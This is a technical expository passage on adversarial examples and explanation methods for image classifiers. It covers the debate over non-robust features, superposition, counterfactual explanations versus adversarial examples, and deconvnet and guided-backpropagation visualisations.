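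A control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports this reading. They repeated the procedure but used a robust classifier to make the perturbations. Small changes seldom alter a robust classifier's output, so these perturbations should carry few non-robust features. The new network gave the correct label only 5.8 percent of the time and followed the shapes 65.5 percent of the time.

They also did the reverse experiment, using a form of inversion. For each training image, they started from a different, randomly chosen image and adjusted it until its representation in a robust classifier's last hidden layer nearly matched that of the training image. The adjusted images should carry the features the robust classifier uses and little else. A network given ordinary training on them classified 85.4 percent of clean test images correctly, and 48.2 percent after an attack limited to an L2 distance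 of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original photographs gave 95.3 and 4.5 percent. Changing only the data made the network considerably more robust, though its accuracy under attack was still well below the 82.5 percent that adversarial training achieved.

Non-robust features would also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted-label images. The designs that learned most from these images were also most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network.

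The results rule out the idea that these perturbations only exploit flaws peculiar to one network, because a new network could not learn to recognise real cats from another network's flaws. Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that, as long as networks rely on non-robust features, nobody can expect an explanation to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. They add that methods that favour natural-looking pictures, including inversion with an image prior, hide features that matter to the network.

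How serious that is depends on how much an ordinary network relies on non-robust features when it classifies an unaltered photograph in which shapes and faint patterns indicate the same class. The experiment shows that these features are enough for a network to learn from, even when the shapes are misleading, but it does not measure that reliance or identify the patterns. Ilyas and colleagues also say that other adversarial examples may have other causes.

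### Leaks, bugs and copied networks

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several responses to the paper, with replies.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations also carried faint traces of robust features. He took ten features from a robust linear classifier and trained a linear model on only those features of the relabelled images. With random labels, it reached 23.5 percent on the CIFAR-10 test images, so part of the 63.3 percent may come from robust features. The true share may be larger, because a simple model can use only some of the leaked information. With shifted labels, the model reached 6.8 percent, worse than guessing. Goh concluded that the shifted-label result was better supported.

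Ilyas and colleagues agreed, and said they had designed the shifted labels partly for this reason. Random relabelling leaves a robust feature uncorrelated with the new labels, so even a slight perturbation of the feature towards the new class creates a correlation. With shifted labels, the feature still strongly indicates the old class, and a small perturbation cannot reverse that.

Goh (2019) also challenged the definitions. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, he constructed a feature that counts as useful and non-robust only because it combines a useful, robust part with a useless, fragile one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that their definitions allow such features but their experiment rules them out. With such a feature, the perturbation would flip only the useless part, so a network trained on the shifted labels would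 fail on ordinary images.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. Each step of his search moved the image towards the wrong class for one network while keeping ten other networks confident of the correct class. The resulting images fooled the target network 98.6 percent of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time, whereas ordinary PGD examples fooled the new network 52.1 percent of the time. When he repeated the shifted-label experiment with his images, the new network gave the correct label for 2.5 percent of test images and the shifted label for 75.9 percent.

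He also showed that a network can be fragile when the data contain no fragile pattern. His images were all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and he gave a tenth of them the wrong label. A simple rule separates the classes even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. But a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its prediction on almost every test image after changes of 0.01. The same network was robust after one pass through the data.

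Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing bugs would not remove the ones that do. They also saw the failure to transfer as support for their account, which predicts that examples without shared features should not fool other networks. This reply is fair, but one of Nakkiran's results fits their account less well. When he used ordinary PGD, with an L∞ limit and ten steps instead of 100, the new network scored 23.7 percent on correct labels and 40.4 percent on shifted ones. It relied more on shapes than on faint patterns, the reverse of the original result. The kind of feature a network relies on more evidently depends on the details of the attack.

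Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations mattered. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1 percent accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images it misclassified. He then trained a new network on only these images, unaltered and labeled with the first network's wrong predictions, and it reached 49.7 percent accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wrong labels from a trained network carry information about that network, so the new network was partly copying the old one.

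Ilyas and colleagues replied that copying features was what they had proposed. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass a "frog" because of the green, and a second network trained on that label would learn that green suggests frogs, which is often true. They also pointed to Nakkiran's images, whose labels matched the first network's predictions equally well. The second network learned nothing about the true classes from those images, so labels that agree with a trained network's predictions are not enough to teach the true classes.

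Later work has largely accepted that both kinds of adversarial example exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights.

### Features that help with only one task

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected to the word "useful". They argued that a feature that captures something real about images should help with more than labelling. They made CIFAR-10 images carrying mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, again by matching representations, and used them for ordinary classification and three tasks that need no labels: recognising two altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. After each task, they trained a linear classifier on the resulting representations and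 divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with the original photographs.

In the worst of the four tasks, robust features kept 79 percent of the original accuracy, while non-robust features kept 31 percent. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained to classify, but poorly between networks of the same design trained on different tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features resemble shortcuts that work for one kind of training.

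They also doubted that the robust features were robust. After training on images meant to contain only these features, one network classified 12.4 percent of images correctly under AutoAttack, a demanding standard set of attacks, with an L∞ limit of 4/255. Under an L2 limit of 0.5, the best figure was 18.9 percent, not far below the 21.9 percent that Ilyas and colleagues reported at the same limit. Much of this disagreement is therefore about which attacks a robust feature should withstand.

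The transfer results change how the features themselves should be described, since a pattern that predicts CIFAR-10 labels but helps little with restoring a picture is unlikely to be a real property of cats. Whether a feature is a real property matters less for explaining a classifier, because a faithful explanation has to include any shortcut the classifier uses, such as the snow in the polar bear pictures.

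### More features than dimensions

One proposed explanation of what makes a feature fragile starts from how networks store features. A layer that outputs 500 numbers has room for 500 directions at right angles to one another. If each feature had its own such direction, activating one would not affect the others. A network can store more than 500 features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Overlapping features interfere with one another, but superposition works because most features are absent from any given image, so the interference is usually small.

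An attacker can make this interference large. Suppose one feature's direction overlaps by 0.1 with each of fifty others. Activating each of the fifty by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the reading for the first feature, although nothing in the image corresponds to that feature. The arithmetic resembles that of the linear argument, with features in place of pixels. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small artificial networks became more vulnerable to attack as they stored more features per dimension, but left open how far this explains adversarial examples in practice.

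Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggested that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. Their toy networks had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability rose with it, except for a dip where features paired off in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

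They could test only the second effect in a real image classifier, ResNet18, because nobody knew how to set the amount of superposition in one. They could not measure superposition directly either, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's representation from a small number of active features. They found that the representations of more robust networks were easier to rebuild, which they took as a sign of less superposition. They also found that PGD attacks raised the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351.

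The ResNet18 result may have another explanation. If adversarial training makes a network discard non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues hold, the autoencoder has less to reconstruct and will do better whether or not superposition caused the fragility. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, joins the two accounts and argues that superposition falls because the network discards fragile features. In the same kind of artificial network, adversarial training reduced the number of stored features, and the features that disappeared interfered more with others than the ones that stayed.

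Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make a more limited claim with stronger tests. They built artificial classifiers in which they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps between class directions, and PGD's attacks closely matched it. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Attacks transferred between networks that arranged their features alike. The transfer rate was 5 percent when the arrangements differed freely and 98 percent when the data forced the arrangements to be nearly the same.

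Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps between classes predicted. With two dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89, but the compression reduced accuracy on clean images to 59 percent. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. They say that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but that they have not shown it to be necessary. They also suggest that a feature that is fragile in one network could be robust in another that stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision.

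### Robust accuracy in 2026

Adversarial examples remain an unsolved problem for image classifiers. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey and testing tool, describes the standard benchmark as AutoAttack run on CIFAR-10 images with an L∞ perturbation limit of 8/255. Researchers adopted AutoAttack after its creators retested more than 50 defended models and found that, in most cases, the published robust accuracy was over ten percentage points too high.

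In a comparison in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), one recent defence, on a widely used network design, classified 86.4 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 48.1 percent under the strongest attack in the comparison. This is an ordinary current result, not the record, but a 38-point gap is large for a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. The paper's own method raised the robust accuracy of a smaller network by about five points and modestly lowered its clean accuracy, a trade-off the paper describes as common. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, some loss of clean accuracy is to be expected, because a robust classifier has to give up features that do predict the label.

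## The dispute over whether adversarial examples are counterfactual explanations

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that makes a network misclassify a photograph. Wachter and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would get an applicant a loan. In general form, both searches solve the same problem:

minimise d(x, x′) over x′, subject to f(x′) = y′

The symbols are the same as in the law-school search, except that y′ is now a label other than the current one. The formula doesn't distinguish attacks from explanations, yet the results seem very different. Telling an applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough reveals something about the lender's model, while showing someone two indistinguishable panda images with different labels only puzzles them. Researchers have proposed several accounts of the difference.

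### Distances and possible worlds

Wachter and colleagues themselves called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". One of their two reasons for still keeping the ideas apart was the choice of distance. Work on adversarial examples favours distances that spread small changes over many variables, whereas an explanation is easier to follow if only a few variables change.

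Their other reason is philosophical. According to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, "if S were true, Q would be true" holds when Q is true in the closest possible world where S is true. Wachter and colleagues argued that an adversarially altered photograph lies outside the space of real images, so it does not describe a possible world and cannot support such a statement.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reasons. They answer the argument from distance with an attack by Su, Vargas and Sakurai that changes a single pixel. Changing one well-chosen pixel was enough to change the network's classification of most images. This change is as sparse as possible and visible to a person, but the redness of one pixel does not explain why a network classified an image as a building.

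Critics of the argument from possible worlds point out that adversarial images still fool classifiers after someone prints them and photographs the prints with a poor camera. They concede that such specific patterns are unlikely to arise by chance. But people can add the patterns deliberately, and edited pictures are common, so it seems odd to call adversarial images impossible.

These replies show that a sparse or physically possible change can fail to explain anything. Sparsity and realism may still be useful, and most later methods for counterfactual images rely on some form of realism.

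### Meaning in the variables

Browne and Swift argue that the same computation produces explanations from tabular data but adversarial examples from photographs because the variables differ in meaning. Income, age and grade-point average are already human concepts, so a change in one of them is informative even when it reveals something objectionable, such as a hiring decision that depended on race. A single pixel means almost nothing by itself. The features a person would consider relevant to "building" are spread across thousands of pixels, and neither a sparse nor a dense change to pixel values will isolate them.

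They suggest running the search on a network's hidden units instead. In their invented example, a network labels a picture "building" because hidden neuron 41435, which generally responds to hubcaps, has an activation of 0.32. If the activation had been 0.87, the network would have labeled the picture "car".

Such an explanation requires a neuron that has been shown to track hubcaps reliably. In 2020, Browne and Swift found the evidence for such neurons mixed. Researchers had found a neuron that responded to many kinds of sports ball, but also one that responded to cats, foxes and cars, and others with no recognisable meaning. Combinations of neurons seemed as meaningful as single ones, which makes the number of candidates practically infinite. Superposition is one possible reason why a single neuron responds to such different things.

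Another difficulty with the hubcap example is that raising one neuron to 0.87 while holding the rest of its layer constant may produce a representation that no image has. In that case, the statement would be true of the later layers, but the worry about impossible worlds would apply to the network's internal representations too.

### The perfect classifier

Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, agrees that the difference has to do with meaning but denies that the type of input determines it. If it did, attacks on tabular data would be the same as counterfactual explanations. But researchers have built such attacks by asking experts which features are irrelevant to a decision and changing mainly those. Others have produced apparently meaningful counterfactual images without using concepts from inside the network.

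He also rejects definitions based on the user's aims, such as hiding a change or showing it. Suppose a postal service pays €5 for every letter that its digit reader sends to the wrong address. A fraudster and the service's engineer might both look for the same misread digit, the fraudster to collect the money and the engineer to fix the reader. A definition based on their aims would put the same image in two categories.

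His own argument starts from an imaginary classifier that gives the correct label to every input that has one. A search starting from an image of a 3 could still find a similar-looking 9 with a different label, so counterfactuals exist. But there are no adversarial examples, because the classifier never makes a mistake. The two therefore cannot be the same, since an adversarial example requires misclassification and a counterfactual does not.

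The argument is sound, but it establishes less about the counterfactual than the example suggests. Perfect accuracy guarantees only that the nearest input with a new label is not a readable 3. That input could be an unreadable shape halfway between 3 and 9, because a perfect classifier can give any label to an image that has no correct one.

Freiesleben also explains why the same search tends to find errors in image classifiers. Training images from different classes lie far apart, so an input close to a photograph that the classifier labels differently is probably off the data manifold, where the classifier is unreliable. Tabular data, by contrast, has fewer variables with simpler relationships, which sparse changes often leave intact.

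### The formal definitions

A second, lesser difference is that a counterfactual, according to Freiesleben, has to be the closest possible input with a different label. Otherwise it may include changes that contributed nothing to the new label. For example, suppose the nearest approved version of a loan application has a higher salary, and a slightly more distant one has that same higher salary but also changes the applicant's gender. An applicant shown the more distant version would wrongly conclude that gender mattered. An adversarial attack, however, can succeed with a larger change than necessary, and larger changes often transfer better between models.

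His definitions put these ideas together:

- An **alternative** to x is any x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- An **ε-alternative** is an alternative whose distance from x is less than ε.
- A **counterfactual** is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from x. There may be several.
- An input is **misclassified** if f(x′) differs from its true label.
- An **adversarial** is an ε-alternative that is misclassified.

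A counterfactual explanation then presents a counterfactual in a way a person can understand, and an adversarial example depicts an adversarial.

To test the definitions, suppose someone redraws a 3 as a 9 in ten equal steps. People read a 3 up to step 4, disagree at steps 5 and 6, and read a 9 from step 7. For now, the search considers only these ten images, and ε is large enough to include them all. The result depends on the step at which the classifier switches from "3" to "9".

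| First step labelled "9" | What people see | Status of that image |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | A 3 | Counterfactual and adversarial |
| Step 5 | No agreed digit | Counterfactual, but not adversarial because it has no true label |
| Step 7 | A 9 | Counterfactual, correctly classified |

If the classifier switches at step 2, the image at step 3 is also adversarial but is not a counterfactual, because the image at step 2 is closer to the original. The two categories overlap, but neither contains the other. Later papers often describe adversarial examples as a subset of counterfactuals, which ignores the requirement that a counterfactual be as close as possible to the original.

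If the classifier switches only at step 9, it misclassifies the images at steps 7 and 8 as "3". These images are not alternatives because their label has not changed, so a search for a changed label would miss both errors. The definition also counts an image as adversarial if it has been redrawn into a clear 9 and the model calls it "8". The usual definition excludes this image because a person would no longer give it its original label.

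A real search covers more than ten drawings. For an ordinary network and a pixel distance such as L2, the nearest alternative is usually a 3 with invisible noise. Under Freiesleben's definition, that noisy 3 is the counterfactual and the well-drawn 9 is only an alternative. For the 9 to be the counterfactual, the search would have to use a different distance or consider only realistic images. Freiesleben leaves open whether a better distance would yield fewer adversarial examples.

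### Loans have no answer key

This account depends on the true label, and some decisions may not have one. Browne and Swift note that a picture either shows a tennis ball or does not, whatever the classifier says. When a bank lets a model decide who gets a loan, however, the model's output is the decision, and no independent fact makes it right or wrong. Freiesleben accepts that only inputs with a true label can be adversarial. On a strict reading, a lending model could then have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. The same is true of a perfect classifier, but because it never misclassifies an input.

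He nevertheless gives an adversarial example in which a loan applicant gets approved by claiming to have two more pets than she has. The approval is a misclassification only if she should still be refused, so someone must already have decided that pets should not matter. Repayment could serve as a standard independent of that decision, but a bank cannot observe whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

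Now suppose the applicant falsely reports an income of £45,000. If someone who really earned that much would deserve the loan, the model's approval is correct for the record it received, so the record is not adversarial, even though the applicant has defrauded the bank. Freiesleben's definition compares the model's answer with the right answer for the record as written, whether or not the record is true of the applicant.

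### When the two searches return the same answer

In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) compared the outputs of counterfactual and adversarial methods rather than their definitions. They proved that three pairs of methods are equivalent under certain conditions.

Two of the pairs involve the search of Wachter and colleagues with a squared L2 distance. Suppose the score near x is a weighted sum with weights w, and let m be the difference between the target score and the current one. The counterfactual search then changes the input by

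m·w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. In this version λ multiplies the distance, so lowering it has the same effect as raising λ in the original formula. As λ goes to zero, the change approaches the one given by DeepFool's formula, provided the target score is zero. An attack by Carlini and Wagner, which weights its loss by a constant c, changes the input by c·w, so the counterfactual search approaches its answer too if c = m/‖w‖².

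For the two-pixel classifier, starting from (1, 1), m is 1 and ‖w‖² is 5, so the Carlini–Wagner attack matches DeepFool when c = 0.2. The 2021 preprint by Pawelczyk and colleagues instead gave an "optimal" λ of ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1) because of an algebra error. Here λ would be 1.25, and the search would stop at a score of −0.2, short of the boundary.

The remaining pair is C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method, and NAE (natural adversarial example), an attack. Both use a generative model, which turns a short code into a realistic record, and look for the smallest change to the code that flips the decision. C-CHVAE can also keep protected features, such as race, fixed. The two methods' objectives are identical if C-CHVAE protects no features and both use the same generator and the same way of finding a record's code.

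Pawelczyk and colleagues also derived upper bounds on how far apart the answers can be when these conditions fail. For the generative pair, the bound is L(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are how far the two methods search in code space and L is the largest factor by which the generator can stretch a distance. For the other pairs, the bound shrinks as x gets closer to the decision boundary, but it can be very loose. In the two-pixel example with λ = 0.1, the bound is about 22, while the answers differ by about 0.009. As λ goes to zero, the bound grows without limit even though the answers converge. The experiments violated none of the bounds, but such loose bounds are easy to satisfy.

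The direct comparisons are more informative. Pawelczyk and colleagues trained logistic regressions and small neural networks on three datasets: Adult (48,842 people, predicting whether income exceeds $50,000), COMPAS (10,000 criminal defendants, predicting whether to release them on bail) and German Credit (1,000 loan applications). They ran each method on the test records, ranked the features by how much the method changed them, and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two methods gave the same ranking. The table shows the average correlations they report for the neural networks.

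| Attack | Wachter search, COMPAS | Wachter search, Adult | C-CHVAE, COMPAS | C-CHVAE, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| NAE | 0.71 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Methods that search in the same way agree closely, whether they were designed to explain or to attack. Two explanation methods can differ more from each other than either does from an attack. The researchers also measured the distance between the records the methods produced, adjusted for the number of features, and counted a match when it fell below a threshold of 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. With logistic regression, the Wachter search matched DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack well even at the stricter thresholds.

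These experiments used the L2 distance for every method and let every feature change. This removed the differences that Wachter and colleagues had emphasised, so the experiments cannot show that those differences are unimportant. Even for the two-pixel classifier, switching from L2 to L1 changed the answer. The experiments also did not test whether the altered records were misclassified, so their results are compatible with Freiesleben's definitions. They do show that a method described as an explanation method can return what an attack would return.

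### Explanations that contradict counterexamples

Explanations and counterexamples are logically connected in any model that gives each input exactly one label. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) defined an explanation of a prediction as a minimal set of feature values, one from which no value can be left out, that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. A counterexample is a minimal set of values that guarantees a different prediction.

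Their theorem is that every explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one feature. If some pair did not, an input could satisfy both, and the model would have to give it two different labels. They illustrate this with rules that predict whether a customer will wait for a table at a restaurant. Two sets of conditions guarantee "yes":

- the restaurant has some customers, and the estimated wait is at most an hour
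- it is the weekend, the restaurant is not in the top price band, and the estimated wait is at most an hour

Three sets guarantee "no":

- the estimated wait is over an hour
- it is not the weekend, and the restaurant is either empty or full
- the restaurant is in the top price band, and is either empty or full

Each "no" set contradicts both "yes" sets, so one list can be computed from the other. Negating one condition from each "yes" set and discarding any result with an unnecessary condition produces the three "no" sets. To obtain an adversarial example for a particular customer, Ignatiev and colleagues take the counterexample nearest to the customer's situation and fill in its missing features from that situation.

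They also tried this on networks that distinguish handwritten 5s from 6s, using black-and-white images and letting only a small patch of pixels vary. For one 5 with a patch of 20 pixels, they found 20 one-pixel explanations. Fixing any one of those pixels at the right colour guaranteed the answer "5". The only counterexample set all 20 to the opposite colour, and the network labelled the result "6". The researchers call this image an adversarial example, but their formal definition requires only a changed prediction. They chose the patch because its pixels should matter for telling the digits apart, so a person might agree that the new image shows a 6. In Freiesleben's terms, it would then be an alternative that the network classified correctly.

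The guarantees are exact, but checking a single candidate is NP-hard, so in practice the time needed can grow very quickly with the size of the model. The number of explanations can also grow exponentially.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, apply similar logic to Lewis's closest worlds. Their example is a model with three binary features that outputs 1 if the first two are both 1, or if the third is 1. For the input (1, 0, 0), it outputs 0. If distance is the number of changed features, the nearest inputs with a different output are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). A complete closest-world explanation has to cover both, so it is "if the second or third feature were 1, the output would be 1".

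Listing every nearest input is often impractical, so one proposal is a narrower kind of explanation that specifies which features must change, which must stay the same, and which can vary freely. In the example, changing the third feature is enough whatever the others are, but changing the second works only while the first stays at 1. A loan applicant thinking of changing jobs could use such an explanation to check whether length of employment had to stay the same. In tests on tree-based models and neural networks, these explanations generally required no more feature changes than popular methods that return a single point. The guarantee covers only what the model will predict, not whether the prediction is right.

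### Attacks put to work as explanations

Freiesleben expected the two fields to merge, and recent methods support this prediction. Ordinary gradient searches on images tend to produce adversarial examples. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) addresses this problem with Counterfactual Attacks, which resemble adversarial attacks but move the image's representation along a low-dimensional manifold. The paper demonstrates the method on handwritten digits and photographs of celebrities. *ATEX-CF* (2026) applies attack strategies to graph neural networks, which classify items by their connections. It uses attacks to find influential connections to add, and combines these additions with deletions to form an explanation.

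Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, use a single search to produce both counterfactuals and adversarial examples while training a model. Once a search reaches a set probability for the target class, they treat the result as a finished counterfactual and train the model to bring such results closer to real examples of that class. They save unfinished results as adversarial examples and penalise the model for errors on them. In their experiments, counterfactuals became up to 90 percent less implausible and the models became more robust. Because this division depends on how far the search has got, a finished counterfactual could still be a misclassified input, especially early in training, when the model has learned little about what the target class looks like.

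### Who supplies the true label

Each of these searches, when run on a photograph, returns an altered image and the model's new label for it. To find out which kind of result it is, a researcher can show the image to people who have not seen the new label. If they still give it the original label, the search has found an error by the model. The error is useful for testing and may expose a non-robust feature, but it does not show what would make the picture a real example of the other class. If people agree with the new label, the image is a candidate for a counterfactual explanation. If they disagree with one another, the image shows where the model's decision boundary lies in a region where people have no clear boundary between the classes.

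The search cannot determine whether an altered input really belongs to the class the model now assigns it, because its objective contains only the model's output and a distance. Adding a generative model makes the image more realistic but doesn't establish what it shows, and a second classifier used to check the class makes errors of its own. For digits and animals, it is easy to ask people, and they usually agree. For a loan, people have to decide whether an applicant with the altered record should get the money, and those who disagree about fair lending will disagree about whether the search has found a reason for the model's decision or a mistake in the model.

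## Sending activations backwards through a convolutional network

Deconvolution, an early form of inversion, takes one number from inside the network and sends it back to the pixels in a single pass, to show which part of a photograph produced it. Unlike the searches for adversarial examples and counterfactuals, which alter a photograph until its label changes, deconvolution leaves the photograph unchanged. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used pictures made this way to improve a leading classifier. Later experiments showed that much of the content of these pictures comes from the photograph and reveals little about why the network chose a label.

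### From one activation to a picture

A deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, needs no training of its own, because it reuses the classifier's filters. A photograph first passes through the classifier as usual. The program stores the position of the largest value in each max-pooling neighbourhood, and these stored positions are the switches. The researcher then picks one activation, meaning one number in a layer's output, and sets all the others in that layer to zero. The deconvnet repeats three steps for each layer on the way down:

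1. **Unpool.** The deconvnet puts the returning value where the switch points and fills the rest of the neighbourhood with zeros.
2. **Rectify.** It sets negative values to zero. The classifier's own activations are never negative, so Zeiler and Fergus wanted the reconstructed ones to be non-negative too.
3. **Apply the transposed filters.** A filter normally turns a patch into one number. The deconvnet goes the other way, multiplying one number by each of the filter's weights and spreading the products over the patch. Where patches overlap, it adds the products up.

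Suppose a pooling neighbourhood held the values 1, 5, 2 and 0, so the switch records the second position, where the maximum was. If the layer above sends back a value of 3, unpooling gives 0, 3, 0, 0. A filter with weights (2, 1) then adds 6 to one pixel and 3 to the next.

Because the switches come from one photograph, the result looks like a small piece of that photograph. The deconvnet therefore uses more information than a method that reconstructs an image from a layer's code alone.

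Zeiler and Fergus took the nine strongest activations of each feature map (the grid of one filter's outputs) across ImageNet's validation photographs and projected each one back to pixels. Second-layer maps responded to corners and coloured edges, and third-layer maps to textures such as mesh. Dog faces and birds' legs appeared in the fourth layer and whole objects in the fifth. The nine image patches that most strongly activated one fifth-layer map seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the map was responding to the grass behind the objects.

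### What the pictures revealed about AlexNet

AlexNet's first layer had filters of 11 by 11 pixels that moved four pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus saw that these filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. The projections from the second layer also showed aliasing, false patterns that appear when a grid samples an image too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters to 7 by 7 pixels and the step to two pixels.

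Their copy of AlexNet left the correct label out of its five best guesses for 18.1 percent of validation images, compared with 16.5 percent for the new network. The first guess was wrong for 40.5 percent of images with the copy and 38.4 percent with the new network.

The changes to the filters may not explain all of the improvement, because the new network also fully connected three middle layers that were only partly connected in AlexNet, which ran on two processors. First-layer filters can be displayed directly as small images, so a deconvnet was needed only to reveal the aliasing in the second layer. The pictures were still useful because they only had to suggest a fault, and the error rate could then be used to test the repair.

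Zeiler and Fergus also checked their projections by sliding a grey square over photographs. When the square covered the region shown in a projection, the activity of that feature map dropped sharply, which confirmed that the region had excited it. But the same test showed that the strongest feature need not decide the label, so an accurate picture of that feature can give the wrong reason for a decision. In a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer map responded to text on the car, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest map responded to people's faces, but the probability of the correct label depended on a dog.

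### Gradients and guided backpropagation

Backpropagating the plain gradient uses the same switches and transposed filters as the deconvnet, and differs mainly at the rectifier, the step that sets negative values to zero. Backpropagation sets the returning signal to zero wherever the rectifier's forward input was negative, because a tiny change to that input would have had no effect. The deconvnet ignores the forward input and sets the signal to zero wherever the signal itself is negative.

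Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two rules and called the result guided backpropagation. The table shows what each rule does to the backward signal (−1, 4, 5) when the forward inputs to three rectifiers were (2, −1, 3).

| Method | A value passes if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the forward input was positive | (−1, 0, 5) |
| Deconvnet | the backward signal is positive | (0, 4, 5) |
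| Guided backpropagation | both are positive | (0, 0, 5) |

Only the first result is a true gradient. Its −1 means that raising the first value would lower the chosen activation. The other two methods discard this negative value, and the deconvnet also passes a 4 back through a rectifier that output zero for this photograph.

Springenberg and colleagues needed a new rule, guided backpropagation, because their network had no max pooling and therefore no switches. The deconvnet produced no recognisable structure from the higher layers without them. When they added pooling to the trained network to provide switches, guided backpropagation still gave clearer pictures. That test may have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage because the network had been trained without pooling, so they repeated it on a network trained with pooling. Guided backpropagation did better again, though they judged the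 methods by how clean the pictures looked.

### Changing the unit but not the picture

If a picture shows what excites a particular unit, selecting a different unit should change the picture. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this on AlexNet in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016). They kept the switches and the record of which rectifiers were on from a single photograph and changed only the starting signal, using the most active unit, then a random unit, then a random positive mixture of all the units in the layer.

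For a given image, the deconvnet, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient each produced nearly the same picture whichever unit they started from, especially in the final layer, where each unit stands for a class. The pooling switches and the record of which ReLUs were on or off determined most of what appeared.

Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to reconstruct images using this record, to measure how much of the photograph it contains. Reconstructions that used only the switches had 36 percent less error than those that used only the on–off record. Using both cut the error by another 15 percent.

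The pictures still contained information about where the main object was. Mahendran and Vedaldi passed them to a standard program that cuts objects out of photographs, and compared the outlines with hand-drawn ones for 4,276 images. They scored each outline by dividing the area it shared with the hand-drawn one by the total area the two covered. With AlexNet, the gradient scored 57 percent, guided backpropagation 56 percent and the deconvnet 48 percent. A blob that was the same for every photograph scored 46 percent. The gradient and guided backpropagation could therefore locate an object, but choosing a class did not make them pick out that class's object.

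These results also cast doubt on the projections of a unit's nine strongest activations. Zeiler and Fergus chose the photographs for these projections because they strongly excited the unit, so the photographs already represent it and the projections may add little. However, Mahendran and Vedaldi could not obtain the customised AlexNet used to make the original pictures, and their own deconvnet pictures were less sharp.

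### Why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained the lack of change mathematically. They began with a network that has random weights and consists of one convolutional layer, a rectifier and an output layer. They proved that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation from any class score approximately returns the input image.

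For example, suppose the two-pixel patch (1, 1) passes through eight filters, two with each of the weights (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). In each pair of filters with the same weights, one counts +1 towards a class score and the other −1.

- Guided backpropagation keeps only filters that responded to the patch and count positively. These are one copy of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1), which add up to (1, 1), the original patch.
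- The gradient keeps both copies of each filter that responded. They count +1 and −1, so they cancel.
- The deconvnet keeps every filter that counts positively, whether or not it responded. The four directions cancel.

If a second class reversed all the +1s and −1s, guided backpropagation would still return (1, 1). If the patch were (1, −1), it would return (1, −1). In a random network, the filters that a patch activates point, on average, in the direction of that patch, so their sum resembles the patch. The cancellations in the other two methods are imperfect and leave noise.

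The deconvnet begins to reconstruct the input image when the network has max pooling. Pooling mostly selects places where a filter responded positively, so the switches, which record those places, restore information that the deconvnet's rectifier rule does not use. The recovery is never perfect, which may explain the odd textures in deconvnet pictures.

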